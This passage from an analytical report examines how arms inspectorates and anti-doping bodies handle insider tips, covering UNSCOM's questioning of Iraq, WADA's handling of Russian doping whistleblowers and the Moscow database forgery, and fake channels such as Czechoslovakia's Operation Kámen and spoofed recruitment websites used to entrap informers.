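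Ekeus recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History (2000) that inspectors, with help from a Scotland Yard specialist, had caught Iraqi staff lying by asking each of them the same questions separately. The Iraqi government then insisted that senior officers sit in on the interviews. When a junior witness said something dangerous, the officer would tell him that he had remembered wrongly, and the witness would agree. By 1996 these interviews had become the subject of a major dispute.

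### What Iraq had admitted before Kamel left

Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, writes that Iraq refused to admit to an offensive biological programme until after the defection. UNSCOM's October 1995 report contradicts him and is the better source, because it was written within weeks of the events. On 1 July, five weeks before Kamel left Baghdad, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of a British official investigation, gives the same date for the admission.

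Much of that admission resulted from the inspectors' work. Iraq could not account for large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and in April UNSCOM reported a high risk that Iraq had used such supplies for weapons. Ekeus described other clues in the Yale-UN Oral History (1998). Iraq claimed that a remote, double-fenced plant at Al Hakam made chicken feed, but the ventilation section of the building plans was missing. When inspectors asked about expensive air filters, officials said Iraqi farmers needed them because of the smell from the cows.

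Iraq's July admission came from both detective work and bargaining. In May Aziz had offered to deal with the biological question if Iraq saw good prospects of sanctions being eased, and UNSCOM's June report was favourable enough for him to go ahead.

The defection led Iraq to admit that it had filled the bombs and warheads, and to name more agents and sites. The inspectors had already suspected this. In July, they had noticed that the gaps in a draft of Iraq's declaration seemed designed to hide any evidence of weapons. Ekeus gave the defection and the documents more credit for revealing Iraq's work on a nuclear warhead, which UNSCOM had known only a little about. The inspectors had uncovered the rest of the nuclear programme much earlier.

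Iraq's new openness did not last. During talks in September, officials insisted that their March declaration on chemical weapons was complete, even though UNSCOM now had the boxes from the farm. They admitted to a much larger VX programme only when inspectors confronted them with evidence from those boxes. On 7 October Iraq submitted revised chapters, which covered only the points the inspectors had raised as examples. With each piece of evidence it revealed, UNSCOM had shown Iraq how much it needed to admit.

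### Experiments on withholding evidence

Police interviewers face the same problem. Suppose somebody stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If they mention the fingerprints first, a guilty suspect can say that he moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. If they first ask him to describe his visit, he may leave the briefcase out or deny having touched it, and the fingerprints then contradict him. An innocent person who moved the briefcase has less reason to hide it. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that asking first helps because a guilty suspect who does not know what evidence the police have tends to contradict it.

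Psychologists call this method the strategic use of evidence. In *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005) tested the timing of disclosure with 58 mock suspects and 116 observers. As they had predicted, the observers were better at telling liars from truth-tellers when the interviewer revealed the evidence late.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, then tested whether interviewers could learn the technique. They had 82 police trainees question 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees who had learned to use evidence strategically judged 85.4 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for those who had not, which is little better than chance. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer had learned the technique.

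The percentages are consistent with two groups of 41, with 35 correct judgments in one and 23 in the other. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with groups this small, the true rate for trained interviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 93 per cent. Related training, in which investigators learned to ask people about their plans instead of their past actions, has had weaker results. Trained investigators were right 65 per cent of the time and untrained ones 55 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

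### Why governments differ from mock suspects

These results are hard to apply to arms control mainly because the experiments measure whether an interviewer can spot a liar. UNSCOM already knew that Iraq was lying. It needed to know how many warheads there were and what had happened to them, and catching Iraq in another contradiction would not necessarily reveal that.

A mock suspect also has to answer alone and on the spot, whereas a government can write its answer in committee, consult its scientists and replace it later. Iraq withdrew its August declaration on biological weapons after less than two weeks, and the inspectors had to wait for a new one.

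A government's contradictions are also weaker evidence of guilt than an individual suspect's. According to Innovations Report's *How to expose a liar*, a summary of Hartwig's doctoral research, truthful suspects mostly expected people to believe them if they simply described what had happened. But a government with no banned weapons may still lie about a building because it houses the president's bodyguards or a secret missile. Researchers running an experiment also know that their evidence is genuine, whereas an inspectorate may be relying on a forgery like the one Zifferero showed Kamel.

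Formal declarations give inspectorates one advantage over the police, because they commit a state to a written account before it knows what the inspectors have. Anti-doping investigators later had a similar advantage over Russia when they received an insider's copy of laboratory data before the official version. In the case of the engineer and the undeclared warehouse, an inspectorate could ask the state to declare every place where it stores machine parts, without mentioning the warehouse until the list arrived. If the list omitted the warehouse, the inspectors would have caught a false declaration without yet giving the state a reason to look for an informer. But they might lose the rotors while they waited, and waiting would protect the engineer only until they used what they knew.

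UNSCOM may have withheld what Kamel said. The day after the interview, Ekeus confirmed the meeting at a press conference in Amman but gave few details, according to Reuters' *JORDAN* (1995). Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (2003) relays a Newsweek report that the inspectors kept his account quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. This is plausible, since Iraq would have had less reason to keep confessing if it had known Kamel said the weapons were gone.

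But the secrecy also kept Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons from the public for more than seven years. In the months before the 2003 invasion, George W. Bush, Tony Blair and Colin Powell all cited Kamel as evidence of Iraq's weapons programmes. A CIA spokesman called the Newsweek report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Smidovich's note confirms that Kamel made the claim to the UN inspectors, but it does not show what he told the CIA.

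## Russian doping reports to the World Anti-Doping Agency, 2012–2020

The first people to report state-run doping in Russia to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) wrote to it while still living in the country, as the engineer with the hidden warehouse would have to. Kamel, by contrast, had already left his country, and his government knew at once.

WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, based in Montreal, and governments and sports bodies share control of it equally. It sets the rules and leaves most of the testing to national agencies and laboratories, much as the IAEA starts from states' own declarations. This arrangement fails when the state runs the cheating. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer whom WADA appointed to investigate, concluded in 2016 that Russia's sports ministry had directed the protection of doped athletes with help from the FSB, the country's security service. Insiders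 who reported the scheme therefore had reason to fear the FSB.

The comparison with arms treaties has limits. Medals matter less to a state than weapons do, so Russia may have tried less hard to find informers than it would at a missile plant. WADA can also take a national agency to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which can keep a country's flag out of the Olympics, and few arms inspectorates can seek a comparable penalty.

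### Pishchalnikova's email

In December 2012 the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, who had won silver at the London Olympics that summer, emailed WADA that she had taken banned drugs on the instructions of Russian sports and anti-doping officials. She wrote that Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, was replacing athletes' steroid-laced urine with clean urine, and that she had proof. *Even with a confession of cheating, the world's doping watchdog did nothing*, a New York Times investigation carried by Anchorage Daily News, reports that a WADA lawyer circulated the message to three senior officials and called the accusations "relatively precise". WADA did not open an inquiry, and the email reached the Russian athletics federation, some of whose officials it accused.

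Accounts differ on who sent the email to the Russians. The New York Times reported that WADA did. A WADA spokesperson told the Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, that WADA had followed protocol by forwarding the email to the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), the sport's world governing body, and that the IAAF had passed it to the Russians. WADA's version is plausible, because its rules at the time required it to give such information to the bodies responsible for the sport. The IAAF may also have had its own copy, since the Sports Integrity Initiative describes the email as addressed to both organisations. But this is a weak defence, because WADA lost control of the email once it forwarded it, and one of the IAAF's vice-presidents later faced allegations of taking part in the cover-up.

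Four months after Pishchalnikova wrote, the Russian federation banned her for ten years. She already faced a doping case, so the ban may not have been retaliation, although it looks like it. According to The Moscow Times' *Olympian Fails Drug Test, Now Faces Life Ban*, the IAAF had suspended her from 31 October 2012 after a laboratory in Lausanne found a banned substance in her sample. The Moscow laboratory therefore could not have invented the result to silence her. She had already served a ban of two years and nine months as one of seven Russian women who had tampered with their urine samples before the 2008 Olympics, and she now faced a life ban for a second offence.

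The Mail on Sunday later alleged that Vitaly Mutko, then sports minister, had threatened her with a life ban unless she withdrew her accusations. The Sports Integrity Initiative found it odd that anyone would retract in exchange for a ten-year ban, unless she had expected a shorter one. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the punishment, if any, was for the email rather than the drugs.

The athlete's record must have made her easy to dismiss, since anyone facing a life ban has a strong motive to offer information. But a source who had not taken part in the scheme would have known much less about how it worked, and later investigations confirmed the core of what she wrote.

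WADA could have begun checking Pishchalnikova's story without contacting Russia. It had recently flagged suspicious results from Rodchenkov's laboratory. It had a second insider, Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency. He had approached WADA officials at the Vancouver Olympics in 2010, and he says he later sent them about 200 emails. Many got the reply "Message received". If anyone at WADA compared his emails with hers, the comparison did not lead to an inquiry.

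WADA explained that it had lacked the authority to investigate, which it gained only in 2015. From September 2011 it had one investigator, Jack Robertson, to cover the whole world. Politics may also have mattered. Over three years Russia gave WADA $1.14 million on top of its normal contributions, though a spokesman said such donations never bought special treatment.

The case advanced only after it left the official channel. Several people at WADA told the New York Times that Robertson, frustrated by delays, leaked information to the German journalist Hajo Seppelt. Play the Game's *Ten years of trouble for a whistleblower couple on the run* (2024) says Robertson told Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, to contact Seppelt directly. Stepanov had secretly recorded coaches, doctors and officials talking about doping. The couple left Russia with their young son days before Seppelt's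 documentary aired in December 2014.

WADA then set up an independent commission. Four months into its work, WADA's president, Craig Reedie, emailed an adviser to the Russian sports minister to assure her that WADA was taking no action critical of Russia's recent anti-doping efforts. A government that receives such messages from the head of an inspectorate has little need to probe the inspectorate by sending it tips.

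### The break-in to Stepanova's account

By August 2016 Stepanova's identity was public, but she was hiding at a secret address in North America. On 13 August, during the Rio Olympics, WADA (2016) announced that someone had illegally obtained her password and opened her account in ADAMS, the database it uses to run drug testing.

Athletes use ADAMS to record where testers can find them each day. Stepanova had raced at the European Championships that summer, so she still had to do this. The Quint's *Russian Doping Scam Whistleblower Claims Her Life is Under Threat* quotes her as saying that the only reason to break into such an account was to learn an athlete's exact location. The family moved. Stepanova warned that any harm to them would be no accident, according to the BBC's *Rio Olympics 2016* (2016).

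WADA discovered the intrusion into Yulia Stepanova's account through routine monitoring, locked the account and warned her. It found no sign that the intruder had opened any other athlete's account, which suggests that the attacker was targeting her in particular. Sky Sports' *Russian doping whistleblower Yulia Stepanova's records illegally accessed* reports that some users had received emails that imitated WADA and asked for their login details, but WADA did not say that the attacker got her password this way.

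Stepanov said he did not know who was responsible. Russian intelligence is the obvious suspect, though the evidence is circumstantial. A month later, WADA blamed a Russian espionage group known as Fancy Bear for a separate breach of ADAMS, according to DW's *WADA slams Russia over hack attack* (2016). The International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* explains that from 25 August the intruder repeatedly opened an account created for the Rio Games. This second breach shows that Russian hackers were interested in the database that August, but it does not show that they had opened Stepanova's account two weeks earlier.

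WADA kept her location in an ordinary database that covered every athlete, so restricting access to her tips would not have protected her. A treaty inspectorate would have similar records, such as flight bookings, visa letters and expense claims. Any of them could lead to a source even if no tip included the source's name.

### The insider's copy of the Moscow database

Rodchenkov had fled to the United States and gone public in May 2016. McLaren then worked out how the Moscow laboratory had concealed positive tests. When the first screening of a sample suggested doping, an intermediary got the athlete's name from RUSADA and passed it to the deputy sports minister, who ordered the laboratory either to "save" the athlete or to "quarantine" the sample. If the order was to save, the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and falsified its own database to match. McLaren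 asked for the laboratory's computer records but did not get them.

In October 2017 an insider gave WADA a copy of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. It still contained many suspicious results from initial screenings that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. WADA also wanted the original database, the underlying measurements and the stored urine so that it could clear some athletes and prosecute others. In September 2018 it lifted its suspension of RUSADA on condition that it received an authentic copy by the end of the year.

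The Investigative Committee of Russia, a police agency under the president's direct control, sealed off the laboratory in 2016. A WADA team arrived on 17 December 2018 and left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access. A second team worked there from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes of data.

WADA's investigators and two forensic experts from the University of Lausanne then compared the Russian version with the insider's. Infobae's *WADA Compliance Review Committee recommends series of strong consequences for RUSADA non-compliance* (2021), which reproduces a WADA statement, says the two matched in many respects but hundreds of suspicious findings differed. Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019), citing the report of WADA's compliance committee, says 245 samples had a suspicious screening recorded in the insider's copy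 but not in the Russian version.

The differences alone proved only that somebody had altered one of the copies. Russia blamed Rodchenkov, who had the expertise and a motive. The experts needed evidence that the insider had never handled, and they found it on the disks that Russia had let them copy.

When a computer deletes a file, it normally marks the space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The laboratory's system administrator, Evgeny Mochalov, had overwritten the free space on the main disk with zeros on 17 December, the day the first team landed. But he replaced the database again on 8 January, and this time the experts could recover parts of the old version. According to WADA, wherever the insider's copy and the Russian version disagreed about a test result, the recovered tables supported the insider's copy.

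Recovered backups also narrowed down when the data was changed. One from 6 January 2019 matched the insider's copy, while one from 9 January matched the version WADA received a few days later. Between those dates, somebody had changed a track athlete's testosterone ratio from more than 4:1, which would have called for further investigation, to 2.3:1. Confirmed findings against a skater and a curler had also disappeared.

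The administrator had set the computer's clock back to 2015 before making some of the changes, so that they would seem to date from Rodchenkov's time. On 8 January he tried to restore the correct date but typed the day and month in the wrong order, so the clock was briefly set to 1 August 2019.

### The planted messages

Laboratory staff had sent each other more than 11,000 short messages through the same database. In August 2019 the Russian sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, drew WADA's attention to some that appeared to show Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, extorting money from athletes by threatening to falsify their results.

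None of the incriminating text in the Russian version was in the insider's copy. Ten messages had been added and three rewritten. One of the rewritten messages was originally from a colleague to Sobolevsky and read, "Tim, we will soon be giving it." In the Russian version, it was a long message from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov about making samples look dirty so that athletes and trainers would pay bonuses.

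The forgery left technical traces. The new text was too long for the space the old message had occupied, so the system split it into two fragments, which happened with no other messages. The identification numbers of the altered messages were out of order. A deleted activity log still contained the original wording.

Another 25 messages were missing from the Russian version. They implicated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who had run the laboratory's sample reception, in swapping samples and falsifying records. As a witness in several cases, he denied Rodchenkov's account.

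### What Russia knew about the copy

Russia knew that WADA had a copy of the data for more than a year before handing the data over itself. WADA (2017) announced on 10 November 2017, within weeks of receiving the file, that it had the copy, and stated the exact period it covered. The same day, Alabama Public Radio (2017) relayed a New York Times report that the file had come from a whistleblower and not through official channels.

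The Investigative Committee responded almost immediately, suggesting that WADA's copy was unreliable and saying that the real data were on hard drives it had confiscated. It also claimed that Rodchenkov, Sobolevsky and others had repeatedly phoned Marina Dikunets, another former head of the laboratory, and offered her money and refuge in North America in exchange for the database. The committee said that she had reported the calls and that it had recorded the negotiations that followed. It announced that it would prosecute Rodchenkov, Sobolevsky and "other yet unidentified persons" for obstruction, according to Sports Integrity Initiative's *Russian investigation denies WADA evidence & State doping* (2017). If this account is accurate, Russian investigators knew that somebody was looking for a copy before WADA said it had one.

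Interfax's *Russian investigators invite WADA to jointly analyze Moscow Anti-Doping Lab's database* reports that on 13 November the Investigative Committee of Russia proposed that WADA and Russia analyse the file together. The committee later complained that WADA had done nothing about the offer. WADA had good reason to be cautious, because a joint analysis would have shown Russia which records the copy contained, and details such as the export date might have pointed to whoever made it. Years later, the committee was still objecting that nobody had let it examine the "alternative copy". Iran made a similar complaint about the documents it saw on a screen in 2008.

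WADA's investigators shared what they had learned from the file with more than 60 representatives of sports federations and other bodies at a meeting in Lausanne, according to a December release (WADA, 2017). The federations needed the information to bring cases, but whenever they opened one, someone in Russia learned which sample was under suspicion. Around 27 August 2018, the biathlon federation notified a Russian athlete that it was investigating one of her samples. On 25 September, an unidentified user searched the Moscow database for that sample. The search also came five days after WADA had made the data a condition of RUSADA's return, so the notice may not have prompted it. The version of the database that WADA received no longer showed the suspicious finding.

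There is better evidence that somebody used WADA's disclosures to choose what to delete. McLaren had published a large collection of evidence in December 2016, including many sample codes. In 2012, the laboratory had tested some athletes repeatedly to see how fast steroids left their bodies, and these tests produced 55 suspicious findings. The Russian version lacked all 38 that the published collection had mentioned but still contained the other 17, which can hardly be a coincidence.

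WADA's compliance committee thought the planted messages explained why anyone would delete records knowing that WADA had a copy. In its view, somebody in Russia had realised that WADA would notice the gaps, and had forged the messages so that Russia could blame Rodchenkov for the deletions. WADA (2021) also concluded that the messages were meant to frame him.

WADA revealed its evidence 14 months before Russia had to commit itself to a version, whereas police interviewers learn to withhold evidence until a suspect has given an account. Russia contradicted the evidence anyway, but it had time to prepare an explanation. If WADA had kept quiet, Russia might have produced a cruder forgery, or it might have felt safe enough to delete much more. WADA also could not have used the file to prosecute athletes in the meantime.

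### The ruling of the Court of Arbitration for Sport

RUSADA disputed WADA's findings, and the case went to three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Their December 2020 award, *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, also addressed the insider's safety. RUSADA had received the insider's copy only in February 2020, with some files missing, and asked for two of them. WADA refused because they could reveal the identity of a confidential witness, and the arbitrators twice sided with WADA.

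RUSADA argued that it could not defend itself against the insider's copy because it could not fully examine the file. Its forensic expert, Paul Wang, added that WADA had assumed the copy was genuine. The arbitrators avoided the problem by first considering what WADA could prove without the copy, and found that the deletions, the changes to the clock and the three rewritten messages were enough to establish the breach. They used the copy only afterwards, to confirm the ten added messages and the 25 deleted ones.

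This seems fair to both sides. Investigators used the insider's copy to work out where to look, but the finding against RUSADA did not depend on it, so WADA did not have to choose between protecting its source and proving its case. An arms inspectorate could try the same approach whenever a tip leads to physical evidence, though it may not often be so lucky. If the administrator had overwritten the disk with zeros once more in January, much of the independent proof would have been lost, and the arbitrators would have had to decide how far to trust a file that the accused could not see in full.

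The Russian explanations were weak. Russian experts said that the administrator had deleted more than 450 backups on 17 December to free up space, but the disk was already about 93 per cent empty. Mochalov said in a written statement that he had been dealing with an unstable system, but a report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability. On the eve of the hearing, the arbitrators learned that Mochalov had severe pneumonia and could not testify. WADA's lawyer asked Wang for even a theoretical explanation of how messages from the insider's copy could have turned up among the deleted files in Moscow. Wang wondered whether the whistleblower might have put them there, but there was no evidence of this, and he then conceded that he had no explanation.

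The arbitrators were convinced even under the strict standard of proof that RUSADA wanted. They still halved the four years of penalties that WADA had sought, according to Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'*. RUSADA (2021) called the findings one-sided and protested that it was being punished over data it had never had access to, but it did not appeal. WADA had not accused RUSADA of the tampering, and RUSADA's own director general had written in 2019 that "we were betrayed". The arbitrators had ruled that RUSADA accepted a duty to get the data delivered, whoever controlled the laboratory.

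The tampering still partly worked. WADA had identified 298 athletes whose samples looked suspicious, and the deletions and alterations seriously damaged the cases against 145 of them.

### How WADA handles tips now

According to Play the Game, a WADA spokesman acknowledged that the agency was "clearly not equipped" when the Stepanovs first approached it. WADA has since built a system for tips that resembles the way an intelligence service compartmentalizes information. It adopted a whistleblowing policy in 2016 and opened an online reporting platform, Speak Up, in 2017, which receives about 150 tips a year. In 2018 it created a Confidential Information Unit to collect intelligence and manage sources, and in 2022 it replaced the whistleblowing policy with one on confidential sources.

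WADA would probably handle an email like Pishchalnikova's differently today. A source handler in the unit would know who had sent it. An investigator would need the details about the laboratory, the dates and the method of swapping samples, but could start work without the sender's name. WADA can now investigate for itself, so it would not have to send the email to the accused federation. Play the Game does not describe exactly how the unit divides this information, but keeping the sender's identity from people who don't need it is the main reason to have a separate unit.

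When a tip grew into the Moscow case, the investigators reported to the compliance committee, which recommended penalties. WADA's executive committee endorsed them, and the arbitrators made the final decision. Forensic reports on the Russian disks could support the case at every stage, and each body could judge those reports without knowing who had copied the database.

Other anti-doping bodies have similar rules on sharing information. The International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many sports, tries to get a source's consent before sharing a tip. Information that could identify the source does not leave the organisation unless the source consents or the law requires it (ITA, 2023). The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Confidential Reporting Protocol* says that the unit is independent of World Athletics, as the IAAF is now called, and does not have to reveal identities. This arrangement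 would have closed the route by which, according to WADA, Pishchalnikova's email reached the Russians.

These protections depend on wording that can change. WADA has been drafting an *International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* to go with its 2027 rules. In its submission on the draft, Canada's anti-doping agency pointed out that WADA's summary implied that anti-doping organisations might have to provide a confidential source's identity, while the article itself did not clearly say so (CCES, 2024). The agency asked for clarification, which a source would want before deciding whether to write.

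WADA's guidelines for managing human sources are based on "documentation, oversight, direction, and risk management", but WADA did not specify in its announcement of the guidelines who provides the oversight. The arbitrators in the Moscow case provided an outside check on the people handling sources, but only because RUSADA contested the charges.

Confidentiality can also protect an inspectorate from criticism. Spencer Harris, an academic and friend of the Stepanovs, says that they moved to the United States after hearing that WADA would take care of everything, and then had to find their own way through the asylum system. In April 2024 they were still waiting for a decision on their 2016 application. WADA's spokesman would not comment because its relationship with any source is confidential. Prospective sources will notice how the Stepanovs live, and although the confidentiality rule is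 sensible, it prevents outsiders from checking whether WADA kept its promises.

Withholding informants' names also makes their reports harder for analysts to assess. Suppose one tip describes how RUSADA hides positive tests and another describes how coaches supply the drugs. An analyst who sees no names might treat them as independent accounts, even though they came from a married couple who had discussed everything at home. Pishchalnikova's report would be even harder to assess. Her earlier ban and recent positive test bear directly on whether to believe her, but anyone who knew about both could find her name in a newspaper.

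The handler can solve part of this by telling the analyst only that two sources know each other, or that a source has something to gain. With about three tips a week, one small unit can probably keep track of such links. But the handler then decides what is relevant, and the analyst cannot notice a mistake.

Reports from the same source are harder to spot when they go to different organisations. An athlete could send the same story to WADA, the International Testing Agency and the Athletics Integrity Unit. If each organisation removed her name before sharing it, the three reports might seem to corroborate one another. To guard against this, each handler could ask whether she had written to anyone else and pass on only the answer. An honest source would probably say yes, but an intelligence officer planting the story with all three would deny it.

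## Fake channels used to find disloyal citizens and officials

In the spring of 1948, the Czechoslovak secret police, the StB, set up a fake American army post near Vseruby, on the Czechoslovak side of the German border. The Communist Party had taken power in February, and people who feared arrest were trying to reach the American zone of Germany. The StB led some of them to the fake post, where they confided in men they took for American officers. Today, a fake website could similarly deceive an insider trying to contact an inspectorate.

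### Operation Kámen

The StB called the operation Kámen, Czech for "stone", after the stones that mark the border. *KAMEN* (Lukes, 2011), a study based largely on Interior Ministry files, describes how an agent would visit people at home, claim to be a courier from the US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps, and warn that the police were about to arrest them. The warning was easy to believe because so many people around them were being arrested.

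Jan Prosvic designed irons and toasters, and the state had nationalised his company. He had little desire to leave and his wife refused outright, but three visits from an agent called "Johnny" and a series of anonymous phone calls changed their minds. On the night of 23 April the local police chief, Stanislav Liska, took at least 60,000 crowns from Prosvic and led the couple and their daughters towards a brightly lit building. The building contained an American flag, portraits of Roosevelt and Truman, and a bottle of whiskey. A man in an American uniform gave the girls Swiss chocolate. He asked Prosvic who had helped him, who knew he was leaving, and which reliable friends in Prague the Americans could contact.

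The "American" then refused the family asylum and had them driven back to the Czechoslovak police. This helped the StB because word spread from the prisons and labour camps that the United States was turning people away. Other victims got a copy of their signed statement and directions to a second American post, and border guards arrested them on the way. Few of these people realised the StB had tricked them. They thought they had got lost in the dark, or that the guards had kidnapped them from German soil.

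Marie Sterbova believed the second version. In June 1950 she handwrote her answers on a form headed "Guestionaire", named a soldier who wanted to escape, and wrote to a relative that she was safe under American protection. She died in prison in December 1951.

Oldrich Malac, a lawyer and former Interior Ministry official who had spent part of the war in the United States, noticed that the "German" guards did not speak German like natives, that the officer's English was poor, and that the typewriter had a Czechoslovak keyboard. He refused to cooperate, but a court still sentenced him to 15 years of hard labour. By the time he could examine the people at the post, he had already tried to flee the country. A source has to test a channel before doing anything incriminating, when there is usually much less to examine.

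It is unclear how much the StB learned from this. Lukes thinks that the victims could reveal little and that the StB's bosses cared more about destroying class enemies than gathering intelligence. Some agents chose people for their property, and one of the party's top leaders bought the Prosvics' villa. Radio Prague International's *Key StB agent who masterminded 'fake' border posts dies aged 92* quotes the view that property was the main motive but that the StB also obtained a very wide range of information, because people named their contacts and the police could often blackmail them into informing. Both views could be right, since Prosvic knew nothing about any resistance but Sterbova and her daughter named several people.

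### The policeman who exposed the false post

The United States found out about Kámen within weeks. On 15 June 1948 it sent Prague a protest note that described the uniforms, the flag, the portraits and the whiskey. The American source was Liska, the police chief who had escorted the Prosvics. He had belonged to an American intelligence network for more than two years when the StB recruited him for the operation.

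The detail that made the protest convincing could only have come from someone who had been inside the post, and few people had. An internal investigation concluded that Liska was the source, and the StB arrested him in December. He withstood five months of interrogation, and the StB released him for lack of evidence. He crossed into Germany in August 1949. In the refugee camp he ran into Prosvic, who had escaped from a labour camp and promptly reported Liska as a communist spy.

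After the American protest, Prague denied everything, and the StB kept Kámen going for another three years. Sterbova walked into the trap two years after the protest, which could not help people who never heard of it. On 31 August 1951 Radio Free Europe, an American-backed station, broadcast a warning about a false post near Cheb, and the operation stopped at about that time.

Much of the evidence relies on Liska's account. Lukes calls it the most comprehensive description of the operation, and the protest note also came from Liska. According to the review *Poodhalené tajemství akce ''Kámen''*, the fullest Czech study draws on a memoir by a participant who had emigrated to Canada. This may well be Liska, since Lukes thinks he probably went there. But the main facts do not depend on him, because the files also contain statements from victims and from "Johnny", and a former head of the StB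 told an internal commission in 1963 that he still considered Kámen a clever trick.

Kámen also damaged the real escape routes. Lukes writes that army officers could no longer tell provocateurs from the couriers whom Western agencies sent across the border. An officer who turned a stranger away might therefore have lost his only chance to escape.

### Imitations of the CIA and of Russian units fighting for Ukraine

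In March 2025 the security firm Silent Push described websites that work much like the false post, except that the victims find the sites themselves. Its report, *Russian Intelligence Service-backed Campaigns Impersonate the CIA to Target Ukraine Sympathizers*, sorts them into four groups. One imitated the CIA. Two imitated the Russian Volunteer Corps and the Freedom of Russia Legion, units of Russian citizens who fight for Ukraine. The last imitated "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian hotline for Russian soldiers who want to surrender.

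The form on the false Volunteer Corps site had fields for age, citizenship, country of residence, military experience, political views, motives for joining, health, bad habits and contact details. These questions would not necessarily have alarmed anyone, since a real military unit would want to know most of these things. The real Legion also collects applications through Google Forms, so an ordinary commercial form was not a warning sign either.

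Some of the fake sites included genuine contacts. One copy of the CIA's site linked to the agency's real Telegram channel but gave a false address on Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a site. On one copy of the Legion's site, the button for people who could not fight led to the Legion's own form, while the button for combat volunteers led to a form that the impostors controlled. A visitor who tested the first button and found it genuine would still not have known that the second was fake.

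People reached the fake sites through search engines. The web addresses often differed from the real ones by a single letter, but few victims would have typed them, and Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reports no sign that anyone advertised the fakes by email. When the researcher Artem Tamoian searched for the Legion in August 2024, Google listed the real site first, but the Russian search engine Yandex listed a fake. Tamoian accused Yandex of helping the security services. He later found fakes above the real sites on Bing and DuckDuckGo too, which suggests that whoever ran them had learned to manipulate search rankings and did not need Yandex's help.

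Silent Push is less certain about who built the sites than the title of its report implies. It "strongly believes" they are likely the work of Russian intelligence or somebody with similar aims. The sites shared registration details, which is good evidence that one group ran all four sets. The evidence that this group was Russian intelligence is more circumstantial. Somebody had spent a long time impersonating the CIA in Russian with no apparent way to make money from it, and earlier reports had linked the FSB to similar operations. Russian intelligence is the most plausible suspect because few others would have a use for a list of Russians who want to join the Legion. Russia has classed the Legion as a terrorist organisation since March 2023, and contact with it can lead to 10 to 20 years in prison.

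Tamoian told Krebs on Security that he had no direct evidence connecting any arrest to the sites. Courts keep most treason and terrorism cases secret, and published judgments can be vague. Mediazona's *Phishing sites collect data posing as the “Freedom of Russia” Legion* (2024) quotes one in which the court says only that the accused wrote to "an agency of the Ukrainian special services". That wording makes it nearly impossible to tell whether the accused had reached the real Legion or an impostor.

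### What Russian courts have confirmed

There is much better evidence that FSB officers pose as Ukrainians in private messages. According to Meduza's *FSB agents impersonating Ukrainians online to entrap anti-war Russians* (2024), the judge in one case wrote that the defendant, Tolpygin, "was unaware" that his contact "Timur" was taking part in an FSB "operational experiment". The court still convicted Tolpygin of passing on military coordinates.

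Mediazona's *Treason‑lite* (2025) describes the first person charged under a 2022 Russian law against "confidential cooperation" with foreigners. Pavel Pishchulin, a former prison service employee, got five years for writing to an FSB agent pretending to be Ukrainian. At least some of the more than 100 later cases under the law began in a similar way. According to Russian Life (2025), the court said Pishchulin had not been entrapped, because the FSB already had evidence that he wanted to work with Ukraine's security service.

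*Majority of Treason Cases in Russia Result of Provocations by FSB* (Goble, 2026) cites an estimate by Yevgeny Smirnov, a defence lawyer at the legal group First Department, that FSB provocations led to most of the more than 700 treason convictions since February 2022. Smirnov sees many such cases, but he has an interest in the argument, and secrecy prevents anyone from checking his figure. Convictions have certainly risen. Memorial's *Number of ‘high treason’ and ‘espionage’ cases this year exceeds total* (2026) reports that courts convicted 284 people of treason and espionage in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 in all the years before the full-scale invasion.

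Searching for a channel may itself attract attention. Memorial's *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025) lists online searches for the Legion among the places where the security forces look for people to entrap. A trap also doesn't need a submission form. *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine's security service warned in September 2026 that Russian intelligence was using counterfeit Ukrainian government pages to collect data on their subscribers. Those pages target Ukrainians whom Russia might recruit, but a fake inspectorate's newsletter could identify its subscribers in the same way.

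### Recruitment sites that specialists could not place

Researchers agreed that the Russian sites were fake, but they have not reached the same conclusion about a set of recruitment sites in Farsi and Arabic. These sites advertised well-paid work for current and former members of the security services of Iran, Syria and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. They displayed Israeli flags and gave Israeli phone numbers.

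Rawnsley counted 16 of them for The Daily Beast and could not establish who was behind them. Intelligence experts told him they were too crude to be plausibly connected to Israel. Amin Sabeti, who studies Iranian hacking, suspected that Iran was using them to identify people willing to work for foreign spies.

Google's security firm Mandiant reached the same conclusion in August 2024. Its report, *I Spy With My Little Eye* (Rozmann, Koksal and Bock, 2024), described more than 35 sites, active from as early as 2017 until March 2024, with a form for the visitor's name, birth date, home address, education and career. Mandiant attributed the campaign to Iran's government with "high confidence", based on its methods, themes and targets. It also reported a weak overlap with APT42, a hacking group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and mentioned that others had earlier suspected Mossad, Israel's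 foreign intelligence service.

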